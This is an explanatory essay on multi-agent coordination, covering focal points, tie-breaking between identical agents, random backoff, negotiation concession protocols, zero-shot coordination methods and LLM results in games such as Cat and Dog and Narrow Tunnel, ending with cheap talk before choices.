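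When Aharon and colleagues combined equal numbers of answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, the Nottingham coordination score was 0.87 lower than for people alone, which would reduce the human average of 2.18 to about 1.3. Since the combined score also counts pairs of two people and pairs of two models, the mixed pairs must have matched at roughly the chance rate or below. The cultural instruction reduced the loss from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam.

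The models did better where the payoffs and the layout gave them more guidance. In the Bargaining Table, GPT-oss-120B behaved much like the fair program. It and a student partner together earned about 61, whichever seat the model took, compared with 51.5 for two students. Model size mattered here, as students earned 32.0 with GPT-oss-120B in the first seat but only 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B.

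The researchers also asked models to predict where missing hikers had been found, using maps of 65 real incidents. The best instruction to think about salient places, such as trail junctions and shorelines, reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall, but by 170 metres (from 2,580 to 2,410) in the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up somewhere salient. This is weaker evidence about focal points than the other tests, because a lost hiker may not be trying to coordinate with anybody, but it suggests that looking for salient places helps only when the other party has gone to one.

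### A checklist for choosing a focal point

A designer who can choose the options, their names or the rule for selecting among them can check four things:

1. Exactly one option should fit the rule. "Choose the unusual year" fails for the list above, because both 1979 and 2000 are unusual in some way. "Choose the latest year" has one answer.
2. Every agent should be able to see the feature that the rule uses, and should know that the others can see it. A red square is no use to an agent that receives only a text description without colours.
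3. The answer should stay the same when the language or the order of the options changes. "First in the list" and "first in alphabetical order" can both fail this test, while a fixed identification number passes it. To check this, add translations to the shuffling test described earlier.
4. The focal option should pay everyone equally, or the agents should know in advance who will get the larger share and why. If a public rule gives agent 1 its favourite this time, agent 1 has no reason to refuse it out of politeness, and agent 2 has no reason to wonder whether it will.

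## Breaking ties with roles, rules and random timing

An option that stands out helps agents that need to make the same choice. It can do harm at the narrow gap, because if driving is the obvious choice for one car, it is just as obvious for an identical car coming the other way. Agents in this position need a way to break the tie.

### Why identical agents cannot take different parts

Suppose two copies of a program that does not randomise meet at the gap. They start in the same internal state, and each sees a gap with a car on the far side. The same program in the same state with the same input produces the same action, so if one waits, both wait. Each copy then observes that both cars waited, which leaves the two in identical states again, so their next actions also match, as do all later ones. The computer scientist Dana Angluin established limits of this kind for networks of identical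 processors in 1980.

Better reasoning does not help, because each copy can work out that exactly one car should go, and that the other copy knows this too, and still have no reason to conclude that its own car should go. A solution has to remove one of the argument's assumptions. A public role gives the copies different inputs, while randomising lets them respond differently to the same input.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, came close to testing this directly. Two copies of an LLM, Qwen3.5-35B, had to clear eight targets, such as coloured balls, and a target was cleared only if exactly one copy picked it. The instructions told each copy to work out a division of labour. When the instructions were identical and the temperature was zero, the copies cleared all the targets in 0.7% of episodes. Naming one copy A0 and the other A1 raised the rate to 93%.

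### Switching after a mismatch

Random switching works best at a moderate rate. Suppose two agents have mismatched in the standard game, and each switches with probability s without knowing whether the other will. They match on the next step if exactly one switches, which has probability 2s(1 − s).

| Chance that each switches | Chance of matching next step | Average steps to a match | Still mismatched after five steps |
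|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | never | 100% |

Yielding too often therefore slows recovery as much as yielding too rarely. Agents with s = 0.1 mostly stay in the same mismatch, while agents with s = 0.9 mostly swap positions and so remain mismatched. A tester who sees only that a pair recovers slowly cannot tell whether to make the agents yield more often or less often.

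Agents with different switching rates do better, for the same reason that mixed pairs of models can match more often than pairs of copies. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, they match on the next step 82% of the time. If one agent always switches and the other never does, they match on the next step every time. A designer who controls both agents could give one a high switching rate and the other a low one.

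### When exactly one of many agents should act

Some jobs, such as editing a shared file or replying to a customer, need exactly one agent. If each of n identical agents independently acts with probability p, the chance that exactly one acts is np(1 − p)^(n − 1). This is highest at p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1). That is 50% for two agents, 44% for three and 39% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the group grows.

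With ten agents acting at the best rate, nobody acts 35% of the time and two or more act 26% of the time. In the volunteer's dilemma, an extra volunteer only wastes effort, but two agents editing the same file can spoil each other's work.

The agents also need to know how many of them there are. If ten agents each believe they have only one partner, and so act with probability 1/2, exactly one acts in about 1% of cases. If they know the right number and can see when an attempt has failed, a large group needs fewer than three attempts on average.

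### Using a difference that everyone can see

Two agents don't need to randomise if they already differ in a way both can see. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone service cut off calls after a few minutes. If both people redialled, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. The local convention was that the original caller redialled.

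This works even if redialling is a nuisance. Suppose restoring the call is worth 6 to the person who waits and 3 to the person who redials. Both would rather wait, but a caller who breaks the convention gets nothing. These payoffs are three times those in the narrow gap.

A right-of-way rule also has to cover every tie that can occur. "Give way to the car on your right" works when two cars reach a crossroads together, but if four arrive at once, each has a car on its right and all four must wait. A rule that gives priority to the car going uphill doesn't help on level ground. A rule based on unique identification numbers always breaks the tie, provided each agent can read the other's number.

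Driverless taxis from different companies now meet on streets where no simple rule applies. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of a standoff between a Waymo, an Amazon Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) that it happened on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room, without clearing the jam.

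快科技 blames the companies' separate software, which gives the cars no way to negotiate priority. That is plausible, but it normally works when one car presses forward and another gives way. A lack of space or the third car's position may have mattered just as much.

Other widely shared "standoffs" had different causes. In November 2026, Alvarez reported in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that one of the Waymos had turned into the wrong lane. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) covers a jam on a dead-end street that December. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" while turning. A third car, coming the other way, could not get past. None of these reports establishes that two driverless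 cars got stuck because each was giving way to the other.

### Waiting for a random time

Agents with no visible difference can create one by waiting for random lengths of time. Early Ethernet networks, in which many computers shared one cable, relied on this. When two computers transmitted at once, they garbled both messages, so each waited for a random number of short time slots before trying again. Each computer waited zero or one slot after the first collision, zero to three after the second, and zero to seven after the third.

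Two computers chose the same delay with probability 1/2 on the first retry, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third, so they collided on all three with probability 1/64. Doubling the range of delays after each collision also helped when nobody knew how many computers were competing, because repeated collisions suggested that there were many, and the wider range spread out their retries.

Random delay works only if the later agent can see that the earlier one has moved. Two cars could each wait a random number of seconds before driving, but the possible delays must differ by more than the time a car takes to notice the other moving. The random numbers must also be independent, since two copies of a program that start from the same random seed will choose the same delay every time.

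### Using the first match as a precedent

Agents that meet repeatedly can randomise until they happen to match, and then use that match as a precedent. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller analysed this approach in 1990 for players who have no shared way of telling their options apart.

If the players choose at random between two equally good options, they match half the time. If they repeat the first choice that matches, they can expect to match nine times over ten rounds, compared with five if they keep choosing at random.

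A mismatch can also provide useful information. Suppose two players have three equally good options and each can see what the other chose. If they mismatch, only one option remains untried, and both can choose it next. They match with probability 1/3 in the first round and with certainty in the second, so over ten rounds they can expect slightly more matches than players with only two options.

After the first success at the narrow gap, one car remembers going first and the other remembers waiting, so even deterministic copies can now take different roles. However, they could either keep the same roles or take turns. In the standard game, repeating a match on A gives agent 1 twice as much as agent 2, while alternating gives each an average of 1.5. If one agent repeats and the other alternates, they will mismatch in the next round, so a designer should specify which rule applies.

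### Conceding in a negotiation

Concession protocols let agents move towards each other without swapping positions. An offer is only a proposal until everyone accepts it, and an agent that makes a less favourable offer can still accept a better one.

*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes MiCRO, a simple negotiating program that first lists every possible agreement from best to worst for itself. On its turn, it offers the next agreement on the list if it has made no more distinct offers than its opponent. Otherwise it repeats an earlier offer. It accepts any offer that is better for it than no agreement and at least as good for it as the worst offer it is currently willing to make.

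Suppose two MiCRO agents negotiate over the standard game and agent 1 goes first. Agent 1 proposes A. Agent 2 rejects A and proposes B. Agent 1 has now made one offer and received one, so it is due to concede. Its next offer would be B, so it accepts B. The order of turns breaks the tie, here in favour of the agent that went second.

With three agents, deciding whose concessions to match is harder. If each agent matches whichever opponent has conceded most, two agents can keep conceding in response to each other while the third concedes nothing. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues therefore have each agent match the opponent that has conceded least, but this rule can cause a deadlock.

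Suppose agents 1 and 3 have each made five different offers and agent 2 has made four. Agent 1 is ahead of agent 2, so it repeats an old offer. Agent 2 is due to make a new one, but it prefers agent 1's offer to its own next proposal, so it accepts. Agent 3 rejects the offer and, because it is also ahead of agent 2, repeats an old one of its own. The counts have not changed, and this can repeat indefinitely.

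The faulty rule counted only one form of concession, and the repair is to count accepting an offer as well. Agent 2's count then rises to five, and agents 1 and 3 are willing to make new offers again. With the repair, the program outperformed the winners of the annual negotiation competitions of 2015, 2017 and 2018.

### Why a role also needs a rule

Yuan and colleagues looked for a way to divide work without the communication channel that negotiation requires, when the agents may have to separate for one target and meet at the next. In the full test, the two copies chose simultaneously and had ten steps to clear all eight targets. Some targets were "competitive", like those described above, while "cooperative" ones counted only if both copies picked them in the same step. Some episodes mixed the two types.

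In one set of tests with the temperature at zero, labels alone did not help. Copies called Leader and Follower, but not told which balls each should take, failed every competitive episode, just like copies with identical prompts. Leader and Follower both picked the most obvious ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

Raising the temperature separated the copies some of the time, but agents that draw from the same probabilities can't always avoid collisions. With K targets, two such agents pick the same one with probability at least 1/K, so they pick different ones with probability at most 1 − 1/K, which is 7/8 for eight targets. To finish in the minimum four steps, they would have to pick different targets with eight, six, four and two left, which has a probability of at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

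Randomising works better than this bound suggests. Two agents that chose uniformly at random from the remaining targets would clear all eight within the ten steps allowed about 98% of the time. The models did far worse, probably because a higher temperature does not make an LLM choose uniformly. Randomising is a bigger problem when the agents must meet, because two agents choosing uniformly from eight cooperative targets would pick the same one only one time in eight.

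Predicting the partner, which researchers call theory of mind, fails for a different reason. If both copies are inclined to take the red ball, each may predict that the other will take it, switch to blue and collide there. This is the s = 1 case from the switching table. The simplest version of the method correctly predicted more than 90% of the partner's choices with cooperative targets, but only about 30% with competitive ones. Seeing the partner's earlier choices did not improve predictions for competitive targets.

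The proposed remedy, Theory of Scene, is a set of instructions that needs no extra training. The model first describes the situation. It then decides whether the roles already divide the work, and whether each target needs the agents together, separately or in sequence. It then works out a division of labour for the whole team and does its own part. For example, both copies might list the balls alphabetically by colour. If they had to meet, both would take the first ball, and if they had to separate, the leader would take the first and the follower the second.

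This closely resembles team reasoning, except that agents use their roles to choose among equally good plans. The table shows the percentage of episodes completed with each method, using Leader and Follower labels in every case. The focal-point instructions came from Aharon and colleagues' study.

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 | 64.7 |
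| Choose what stands out | 47.3 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| Predict the partner | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 71.1 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

Part of the gain came from identifying what each target required. Without that step, success in the mixed episodes fell to 18%. But adding the same steps to the prediction method raised its average only to about 79%, because each copy still acted on its own guess about the other.

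When the two copies saw the targets in different orders, copies that predicted each other did better on competitive tasks, completing 92% of episodes, but completed no cooperative episodes because they no longer agreed on which target came first. With Theory of Scene, the copies often sorted the names themselves and still completed 99% of competitive, 92% of cooperative and 81% of mixed episodes.

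The instructions supply part of the convention by telling the model to put the targets in a standard order. Even so, one agent using them succeeded in 97% of episodes with a partner that simply took the most useful action.

Theory of Scene also improved results in two existing tests. In one, five agents harvested a shared resource, which lasted for 85% of the game on average, compared with 32% when the agents predicted one another. Their total harvest rose from 207 to 400. In the other, a cooking game, output relative to a common baseline rose from 1.41 to 1.67.

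In one scenario from the longer harvesting games, half the runs had collapsed by round 12, typically because the agents divided up the whole resource in a single round instead of the half they could safely take. Agents that reason alike can settle on a good plan without talking, but they can also all make the same mistake at the same time.

### Why groups overcorrect

Identical agents can also fail by all trying to fix the same problem. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of LLMs with earlier data from groups of people. In groups of two to 17, each member privately chose a number, and the group had 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learned whether the total was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much.

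Suppose the total of a three-member group is 12 too low. If each member adds 12, the total becomes 24 too high, and if each then subtracts 24, it becomes 48 too low. Each member should instead correct a third of the error, which identical agents can do without breaking symmetry. But if the total is only 1 too low, exactly one member should move, and identical agents again have no way to choose which one.

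The models' results fit both parts of this account. On average, groups of people corrected about 77% of the error after each round, while groups of LLMs corrected about 139%. When two or three copies of DeepSeek-V3 failed despite knowing the size of the error, they finished only 1.2 away from the target on average.

The table gives the percentage of games solved when players knew the size of the error.

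| Group | 2–3 members | 4–7 members | 10–17 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 52 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 98 | 80 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed models | 14 | 0 | 0 |

These are older models, and people did not always outperform them. In groups of four to seven that knew only the direction of the error, DeepSeek-V3 solved every game when it reasoned step by step, while people solved 48%. But people improved more reliably from one game to the next.

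Some people also simplified the problem by keeping the same number, which left the others with fewer changing choices to adjust to. In the games with exact feedback, 4% of people in the smallest groups and 19% in the largest kept the same number throughout a game, but no LLM agent ever did.

Neither mixing models nor telling each agent to develop a consistent role different from the others' produced this division of labour. Like the bare Leader and Follower labels, that instruction did not specify who should do what.

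Maini and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its previous number. During training, the chance that it did so rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Groups often solved the most games at intermediate stages of training, when some agents changed their numbers and others kept theirs.

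## Giving agents that have never met a shared principle

Theory of Scene worked partly because both copies received the same instructions and each had a role. Agents from different companies may have neither, and may meet only once. Their designers cannot agree in advance on what to do in every situation, because nobody can list them all, but they could agree on a general principle and leave each agent to work out what it implies.

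Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting independently developed agents to work together the first time they meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked what learning rule designers should agree on if they do not know which games their agents will face. A legitimate answer would be "avoid signals that could just as well mean the opposite", but not "a light means there is a cat", which is a convention for one particular game.

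### Treating interchangeable options as interchangeable

Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they each earn 1, unless it is the tenth lever, which earns them 0.9. If they pull different levers, they earn nothing. Two agents trained together will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time. Agents trained separately will usually settle on different ones, so their expected reward is only 1/9, or about 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, the only one they can both single out without shared labels.

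Other-play is a training method that leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever. It randomly relabels the interchangeable levers for each partner during training, so an agent gains nothing by learning "always pull lever three". Agents can still recognise the 0.9 lever by its reward, however the labels change.

Hu and colleagues also tried other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. One standard method produced agents that scored 24.0 with their training partner and 2.5 with independently trained partners. With other-play, which shuffled the card colours, the score with independently trained partners rose to 15.3. Adding a training task raised it to 22.1. In a small test, 20 members of a board-game club averaged 15.8 with an other-play agent and 9.2 with a conventional one.

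Other-play can still leave ties between plans. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents choose between two levers twice, gaining 1 for each match and losing 1 for each mismatch. They have to guess in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and other-play rates these plans equally. Two agents with the same plan expect a total of 0.5. If one plans to repeat and the other to switch, they always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first, and their expected total is −0.5.

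A shared tie-breaking rule would solve this, but it could be just as arbitrary as the conventions the designers were trying to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. "Repeat what worked" seems to count as a high-level idea.

Other-play also requires a list of which options are interchangeable. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, remove this requirement by strongly rewarding agents for keeping their choices random during training. They prove that, in an idealised version of training, a large enough reward leads every run to the same behaviour, which treats interchangeable options alike. The method set a new record for independently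 trained agents in Hanabi. In another game, Yokai, a reward large enough to make all the runs agree produced extremely poor play.

### Ignoring unstated meanings

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) train agents to interpret past moves as if the partner had made them at random, while expecting good play from then on. When a Hanabi player is told that a card is green, the card is green whatever the partner intended, but inferring that it is safe to play depends on a convention.

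The method was tested on a game called Cat and Dog. Alice can see whether the animal on her side of a wall is a cat or a dog, and Bob cannot. She can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, remove the wall at a loss of 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Unless she ends the game, Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains 0.5. Alice and Bob share all gains and losses.

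Removing the wall guarantees a payoff of 10 − 5 = 5. Using the light has no deduction, so it would yield 10 if both players knew what the signal meant. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes. If Bob understands the signal half the time, the average payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. Signalling beats removing the wall only if Bob has more than a three in four chance of understanding.

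Off-belief learning leads Alice to the safe answer, which is to remove the wall. If her use of the light is random, Bob learns nothing from it, so he should decline to guess and take 0.5. If the wall is gone, he can see the animal whatever her reasons for removing it. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the wall. A level-1 player in the level-k model would end the game, because it expects Bob's next move to be random as well.

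Agents trained through self-play won 10 points in about half of the pairings between separate training runs and lost 10 in the rest. Agents trained with off-belief learning won 5 points every time. In Hanabi, the off-belief agents scored about 20.9 points both with their own training partner and with independently trained ones.

Designers can repeat the method so that each level interprets past moves as if the level below had made them. Four levels raised the Hanabi scores to 24.1 and 23.8. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses the same hierarchy to locate conventions in existing players.

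The method can't help when two agents each move once, at the same time, because neither has a past move to interpret. In a game with two equally good ways to match, separate training runs can settle on different ones. Hu and colleagues suggest having the algorithm treat one player as moving first, but then the designers must also agree on which player that is.

### Two opposite "natural" signals

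In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on the game Cat and Dog. Some models were "text agents", which chose each move after reading a description of the game. Others were "code agents", which wrote a program in advance that could play either role. The researchers told both kinds in their prompts that they would play with independently developed partners.

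The text agents averaged well below 5 when paired with other models. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and recognised that neither meaning of the light was inherently better. It signalled anyway, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated the light as a warning, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, and guessed wrong.

A model that looks for a reason to prefer one code will find one, but another plausible reason can support the opposite code. Some code agents listed cat before dog and on before off, so "on" meant cat. Others put off before on, as 0 comes before 1, so "off" meant cat. Even alphabetical order depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). The models were also more tempted to signal because they were reluctant to pay 5.

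Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position to see what it tended to do. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so no partner could infer the animal from the light, however well it understood them. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. As Bob, they declined to guess when the light was their only clue.

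Changing the wording without changing the payoffs also affected behaviour. When the signals were a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often.

In another test, each model was told that its partner was an identical copy. This could have helped, because a model playing Bob could work out what it would have done as Alice, and one with a stable code would earn 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of the animal. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo saw a dog, they removed the wall only about half the time, down from over 95%. The models evidently expected a copy to share their code, but most of them did not have a consistent one.

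### More reasoning and newer models

Extra reasoning can reveal that a signal is ambiguous, but it can also produce a better argument for one interpretation. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 when Hayler and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high. They found that the smaller models became more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.2 at low effort, −0.8 at medium and 0.4 at high, but those differences could be due to chance.

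Three newer models responded in the opposite direction. The table shows how often each model removed the wall as Alice. In nearly all other cases, the model signalled.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Designers therefore cannot assume that a stronger model or more reasoning will solve the problem.

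### Two written principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents the same short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. In the one they wrote by hand, they tell an agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different, equivalent signal could replace the one in question and, if the players are in symmetric positions, whether they could swap roles. They add that most actions rely on some convention, so the agent must judge whether the convention is arbitrary or essential.

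An automated search produced another principle. GPT-5.4 proposed and edited candidate texts, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for two of the games. A separate critic revised the programs to follow each candidate, and the search favoured texts that made independently written programs work well together. The winning text is about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one. Agents following it should prefer actions that would "still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations" and avoid actions that work only if the partner infers one particular unstated reason.

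The handwritten principle solved Cat and Dog for text agents. The 16 possible pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 without help. Examples of good coordination from three other games raised the average to 4.3, and the principle raised it to 5.0. Each pairing played only five games, so the benefit of the examples is uncertain, but with the principle every pairing earned exactly 5.

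### Nine games

The main study covers nine games, each designed to isolate one difficulty. The table shows how often two copies of a text agent failed badly before and after Hayler and colleagues added the handwritten principle.

| Game | What the agents must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Choose between an ambiguous signal and a costly reveal | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
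| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds, with time to learn a code | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | Learn a code when the sender cannot see which signal appears | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Reveal a card through an action, where only one code earns the most | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Do the same where two codes are equally good | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
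| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a gap that fits one | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that pay well together | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Permuted Levers | Find the same lever when each agent sees different numbers | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

Failures became less common in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The average score rose in fewer games, five for Grok and three for GPT-5.2. Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

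Hayler and colleagues do not give an equivalent count for the automatically found principle. In their overall comparison, that principle improved Grok's results as a text agent more than the handwritten one did. It also modestly improved results when programs from different models played together, but not when the programs came from the same model. Neither principle raised text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

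Code agents generally coordinated worse, and the handwritten principle clearly helped their programs in only two games. In Cat and Dog, the average between different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5. The other game, Semantic Selection, is not among the nine and is described below.

### The narrow tunnel

Narrow Tunnel is a small version of the narrow-gap problem. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and must swap places. They move simultaneously, the middle tile holds only one agent, and each turn carries a penalty of 1. If both try to enter the middle tile at the same time, neither moves. The agents know which end they start from, so the rule "the one heading right goes first" works well if both follow it.

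GPT-5.2 wrote a program with that rule, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one in which the agent heading right waits. Each program coordinates with a copy of itself, but the two fail when paired with each other. If GPT's program is heading right, both agents try to go first (mutual insistence). If Claude's program is heading right, both wait (mutual deference).

Programs written by different models failed in 17% of games on average. Even programs that the same model wrote on separate occasions could fail when paired. Two of the three pairs written by Claude Opus 4.5 always failed.

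In Permuted Levers, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program that copies the partner's last choice after a mismatch, so two copies of the program can keep swapping levers. To prevent this, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a rule meant to make only one agent follow the other. Its program did poorly with a copy of itself but well with DeepSeek's.

### When a label and a payoff disagree

LLMs can also coordinate through words, much as people use labels as focal points. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, action A can stand for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. Either convention can earn 10, while a safe option earns 8 without one. Most code agents independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, so programs written by different models averaged 9.5. Other-play would have taken the safe 8, because it treats the two conventions as interchangeable.

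In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code earns 10 every time. Some models chose it for the payoff, while others kept the alphabetical code. Programs written by different models averaged 6.5, less than the safe option would have earned.

The Semantic Selection game reduces this conflict to a choice of lever. One lever gives a reward of 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow. If the arrow lever's reward is 1, an agent should choose the higher-reward lever whenever it thinks its partner is more than 49.8% likely to do the same. The difference in reward hardly affects this threshold, so the agent needs to know which clue its partner will follow.

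Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, and the other models varied. With the handwritten principle, they consistently chose the higher payoff, even though the principle contains no rule for ranking payoffs against labels. The principle did not significantly help in a related game where agents chose between an alphabetical code and a slightly better-paying one.

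### The cost of playing safe

A rule against arbitrary conventions can stop agents from forming a useful one. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Alice can reveal the answer in each of the ten rounds, which earns 5 × 10 = 50. She can instead use signals consistently from the start. If Bob declines to guess in the first round and then learns the correct answer, he will know the code for the other nine rounds, and they will earn 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5.

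Without the principle, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both revealed the answer every time and scored 50. This appears as an improvement in the table above because a game counts as a failure only if it scores 49.5 or less, so agents that always take the safe 50 cannot fail. Off-belief learning would have the same drawback, since it treats the partner's earlier signals as random and so never learns from them.

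The principle also lowered scores in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Programs by different models had averaged 9.5 with their shared alphabetical code. With the principle, the average fell to 7.1, below the safe 8, as some programs stopped using the code and others kept it. An arbitrary convention can still be worth using if the other agents already share it.

Hayler and colleagues prefer excessive caution to relying on brittle conventions, which can fail catastrophically. The Brittle Bridge results support this view. A collapse lowers the score by 1,000, and without the principle Grok's average was −150, about what seven collapses in 50 games would produce. With the principle, the average was −16, so no collapse can have occurred. The failure rate doubled because each agent waited for the other to step onto the bridge, but waiting lowered the score far less than falling would have.

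Their preference is less convincing when the agents will meet repeatedly, because a code that works from then on may be worth one early misunderstanding. A designer could limit the principle to first meetings and irreversible mistakes, and add that agents should keep using any signal that has already worked. Hayler and colleagues did not test such a rule.

Retreating also requires a safe place to retreat to, and the narrow gap has none. Any rule about which car goes first would fail the handwritten principle's role-swapping check unless the agent judged the rule essential. The text agents may have judged such a rule essential in Narrow Tunnel, where they kept crossing successfully. The standard game has no safe option either, and none of the nine games includes the standard game's conflict over which match is better.

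## Adding talk before the choice

Agents that have neither a shared convention nor a safe option may still be able to talk before they choose. Economists call this cheap talk when the messages have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and make claims that the listener cannot check.

### When a message is worth believing

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give two tests for a message about what an agent plans to do. Suppose agent 1 in the standard game says "I'll choose A". The message is self-committing if agent 1 would want to keep its word once agent 2 believed it. The message passes this test because agent 2 would then choose A, and agent 1 would want to match. The message is self-signaling if agent 1 wants agent 2 to believe it only when it is true. It passes this test too, because if agent 1 were going to choose B, it would want agent 2 to expect B.

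Even a message that passes both tests may have no effect. Every game with cheap talk has an equilibrium in which speakers talk at random and listeners ignore them, and Hodgson thought that act-utilitarians would be stuck in it. Farrell and Rabin reply that people who share a language start from the literal meaning of a remark and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Their reply, like Regan's answer to Mackie, assumes an existing practice of speech. The assumption seems safe for agents that already share a language.

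When the agents have no conflict, a single message is enough to coordinate them. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two colleagues want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. The station is the obvious meeting place, so without talking they might both go there and get a payoff of 1 each. If one of them names a good restaurant before they set off, they get 3 each.

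### Two agents that announce at once

Talk achieves less when the agents prefer different matches and both of them speak. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models this for two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) explains that both agents announce a plan at the same time. If the plans fit together, the agents carry them out. If the plans clash, the agents disregard them and announce again, or play the mixed equilibrium if they have no rounds left. The agents have no basis for deciding which of them should give way, so both choose with the same probabilities.

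Suppose the agents in the standard game have one round of talk. If their announcements clash, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2/3 to each. Let p be the probability that agent 2 announces its own favourite, B. If agent 1 announces A, it gets 2 when agent 2 also announces A and 2/3 when they clash, for an average of 2(1 − p) + 2p/3. If agent 1 announces B, it gets 1 when agent 2 also announces B and 2/3 when they clash, for an average of p + 2(1 − p)/3. The two averages are equal when p = 4/5, so each agent announces its own favourite four times in five.

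Their plans then agree with probability 2 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 32%. In the other 68% of cases, they still coordinate by chance 4/9 of the time, which adds 30 percentage points. One round of talk therefore raises the coordination rate from 44% to 62%, and each agent's average payoff from 0.67 to 0.93.

A second round adds much less, raising the coordination rate only to 66.4%. Agents now lose little from a clash in the first round, because it leads to another round worth 0.93, so each agent opens with its own favourite 94% of the time. With three rounds, the agents open with their own favourites more than 99% of the time and reach most of their agreements in the last round.

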